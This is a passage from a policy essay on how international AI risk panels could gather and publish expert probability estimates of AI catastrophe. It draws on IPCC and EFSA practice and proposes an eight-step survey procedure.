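| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI authors, 5%; tournament AI experts, 3% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% |

The scale is too coarse for rare catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, which would justify very different precautions. The separate confidence rating would be more useful for AI. An assessment body could give a probability of 3% and add that confidence is low because the evidence is limited and experts disagree.

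Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while authors check that the wording matches the full report. This process makes it hard for governments to disown the findings, but it is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and says that approval has become more difficult as climate change has grown more politicised. AI changes too fast for such a cycle. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Seven months later, Bengio said that the three conditions for it were all present in a real system.

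The UN panel's findings don't need government approval. Before the UN settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise with notes of dissent and an advisory council that could change wording by a two-thirds vote. That might have won more political support, but it would have let a large bloc remove sentences it disliked.

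Consensus can also hide extreme outcomes. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by the end of the century, a range that left out future rapid changes in ice flow because scientists couldn't yet model them well. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC should give more attention to such possibilities. In 2021 the IPCC said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 with very high emissions, and marked this as low confidence. A body assessing AI risk could likewise publish the high estimates beside the typical ones, with a note on who gave them and why.

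### An official guide to asking experts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, often needs numbers that experiments have not provided. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) divides the work among three groups. A working group defines the question, a steering group chooses the experts and the method, and an elicitation group trains the experts and collects their judgements. This makes it harder for anyone who wants a particular answer to control the whole process.

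The guidance covers the Sheffield method, Cooke's performance weighting and a form of Delphi. In the Sheffield method, experts make private estimates, then meet and agree on what a neutral observer would believe after hearing them all. This suits a small group whose members have different evidence. It would suit AI extinction risk less well, because participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk argued for eight weeks without coming close to agreement.

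### What regional balance changes

Neither AI body asks its members for probabilities, so nobody can measure how balance affects their estimates. But survey results allow a rough calculation. Suppose Asia-educated researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk is three percentage points above everyone else's, which is an assumption because the published regional figures are medians. Doubling their share of a panel from 20% to 40% would then raise the panel's mean by:

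0.20 × 3 = 0.6 percentage points

The mean estimate of 40 randomly chosen AI authors would have a margin of error of about seven points, because individual estimates vary widely (the standard deviation is 23 points). The choice of individuals would matter far more than the regions they come from.

The balance of specialities could matter more too. The mean was about 16% among AI authors and 34% at the 2026 summit on existential security, though the summit's question wasn't limited to AI. If those figures held for a panel, raising its share of safety specialists from 10% to 40% would add:

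0.30 × 18 = 5.4 percentage points

Neither body has a rule on this kind of balance. Regional balance could still matter if researchers the surveys never reached, such as those who publish only in Chinese, hold very different views.

There is better evidence that membership affects which harms a body examines. The UN panel gives much more space to language and culture than the Safety Report does. The panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A panel with eight African members, one of them Ethiopian, seems more likely to notice such an error than a team working mostly in Europe and North America.

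But membership can't be the only reason. The General Assembly asked its panel to cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the Safety Report in 2026, partly to complement the UN panel's work, and dropped topics such as bias and privacy that the 2025 edition had covered.

Trust is harder to measure, because governments that vote for a panel may still reject its findings. The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the UN panel by consensus, then approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that China, Russia and European allies voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The United States voted against the members even though two of them are American. Bengio's team has a Chinese nominee but no American one, so both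 bodies have broader support than China or the United States alone could give them.

Regional balance on the UN's AI panel doesn't resolve doubts about money or wording. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published four days after the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, reports close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI, a consensus of all 40 members, leaves out the people who build it, and argues that wording meant to be neutral is itself political.

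### A procedure for collecting estimates

An assessment body could collect estimates from researchers beyond its own members. Eight African members are far too few to show what African researchers think, because if about half of them held a view, the margin of error would be about 35 percentage points. The General Assembly limits its panel to assessing existing research, but outside researchers could run a survey while the panel advised on its design, much as the Safety Report's team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The survey would have eight steps.

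1. Define the harm and the date. One good choice is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, because forecasters answered almost the same question in 2022 and 2026. A smaller harm with an earlier date would let people check some of the answers.

2. Recruit by region and employer, and publish the composition. The invitation list should include people who publish in languages other than English and staff at leading AI companies, two groups that existing surveys mostly miss. The organisers should record country of education, country of work, employer and speciality separately, and publish response rates for each group so that readers can see who is missing.

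3. Randomise the wording within every region. With two versions assigned at random, the organisers could measure whether a phrase affects people in one region more than in another.

4. Translate the questions and test them. A few people in each language should explain in their own words what they think the question asks, since a term like "disempowerment" may have no close equivalent. Bilingual researchers could then answer in a randomly chosen language. About 200 in each half would give a good chance of detecting a 14-point effect on the share who put the risk at 10% or more.

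5. Ask separately about progress and danger. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, would work well here. In them, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities. Experts could give each scenario a probability, then estimate the risk of catastrophe in each. Readers could then see whether two regions disagree about the speed of AI or its dangers, and update the totals as events rule scenarios out.

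6. Publish results by group before any pooled figure. Once a single number is in the headlines, few readers will look for the disagreement behind it. Each group's result should include its size, median and spread. Governments may comment on the text, but they should have no vote on the figures.

7. Show the pooled result under several rules. Publishing only one would hide a choice that can change the answer about sixfold, as it did for the adversarial collaboration. If the rules roughly agree, readers can stop worrying about the choice.

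8. Record interests, including the organisers' own. Respondents could say whether they own shares in an AI company or depend on a donor with a position on AI risk. The organisers should publish the results with and without these people, but never their individual answers. They should also name their funders, as the General Assembly already requires for voluntary contributions to its panel.

### Objections

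A survey like this would cost more than a literature review. With 400 replies from each of five regions and the $50 payment used in the 2023 survey of AI authors, payments would total $100,000, before translation and staff. At a 15% response rate, the organisers would need to invite about 13,300 people, fewer than the roughly 20,000 invited in 2023. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding enough qualified people in the regions that supplied few replies in 2023. Where 400 replies aren't possible, the organisers should publish a wider margin of error rather than add people who know little about AI.

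A more serious objection to publishing numbers is false precision. A figure of 3% looks like a measurement, and journalists will repeat it without the caveats. But vague words leave each reader to guess a number, and two ministers who read that a catastrophe is "possible" may imagine 0.1% and 20%. Publishing the range within each group, with a rating of confidence in the evidence, would make the uncertainty harder to miss, though some people would still quote only the median.

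Governments could also misuse national figures. If one country's experts gave a median of 4% and another's gave 9%, the first country's government might cite its figure to reject an international agreement, even though the gap could come from a few experts choosing a different round number. The organisers can reduce this risk by publishing results for broad regions and withholding those for countries with small samples.

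The survey's organisers would find it harder to stop a government from pressing its researchers for a convenient answer. Hosting the survey abroad and collecting no names would help. If researchers in a country still couldn't answer safely, the organisers should leave that country out and explain why.
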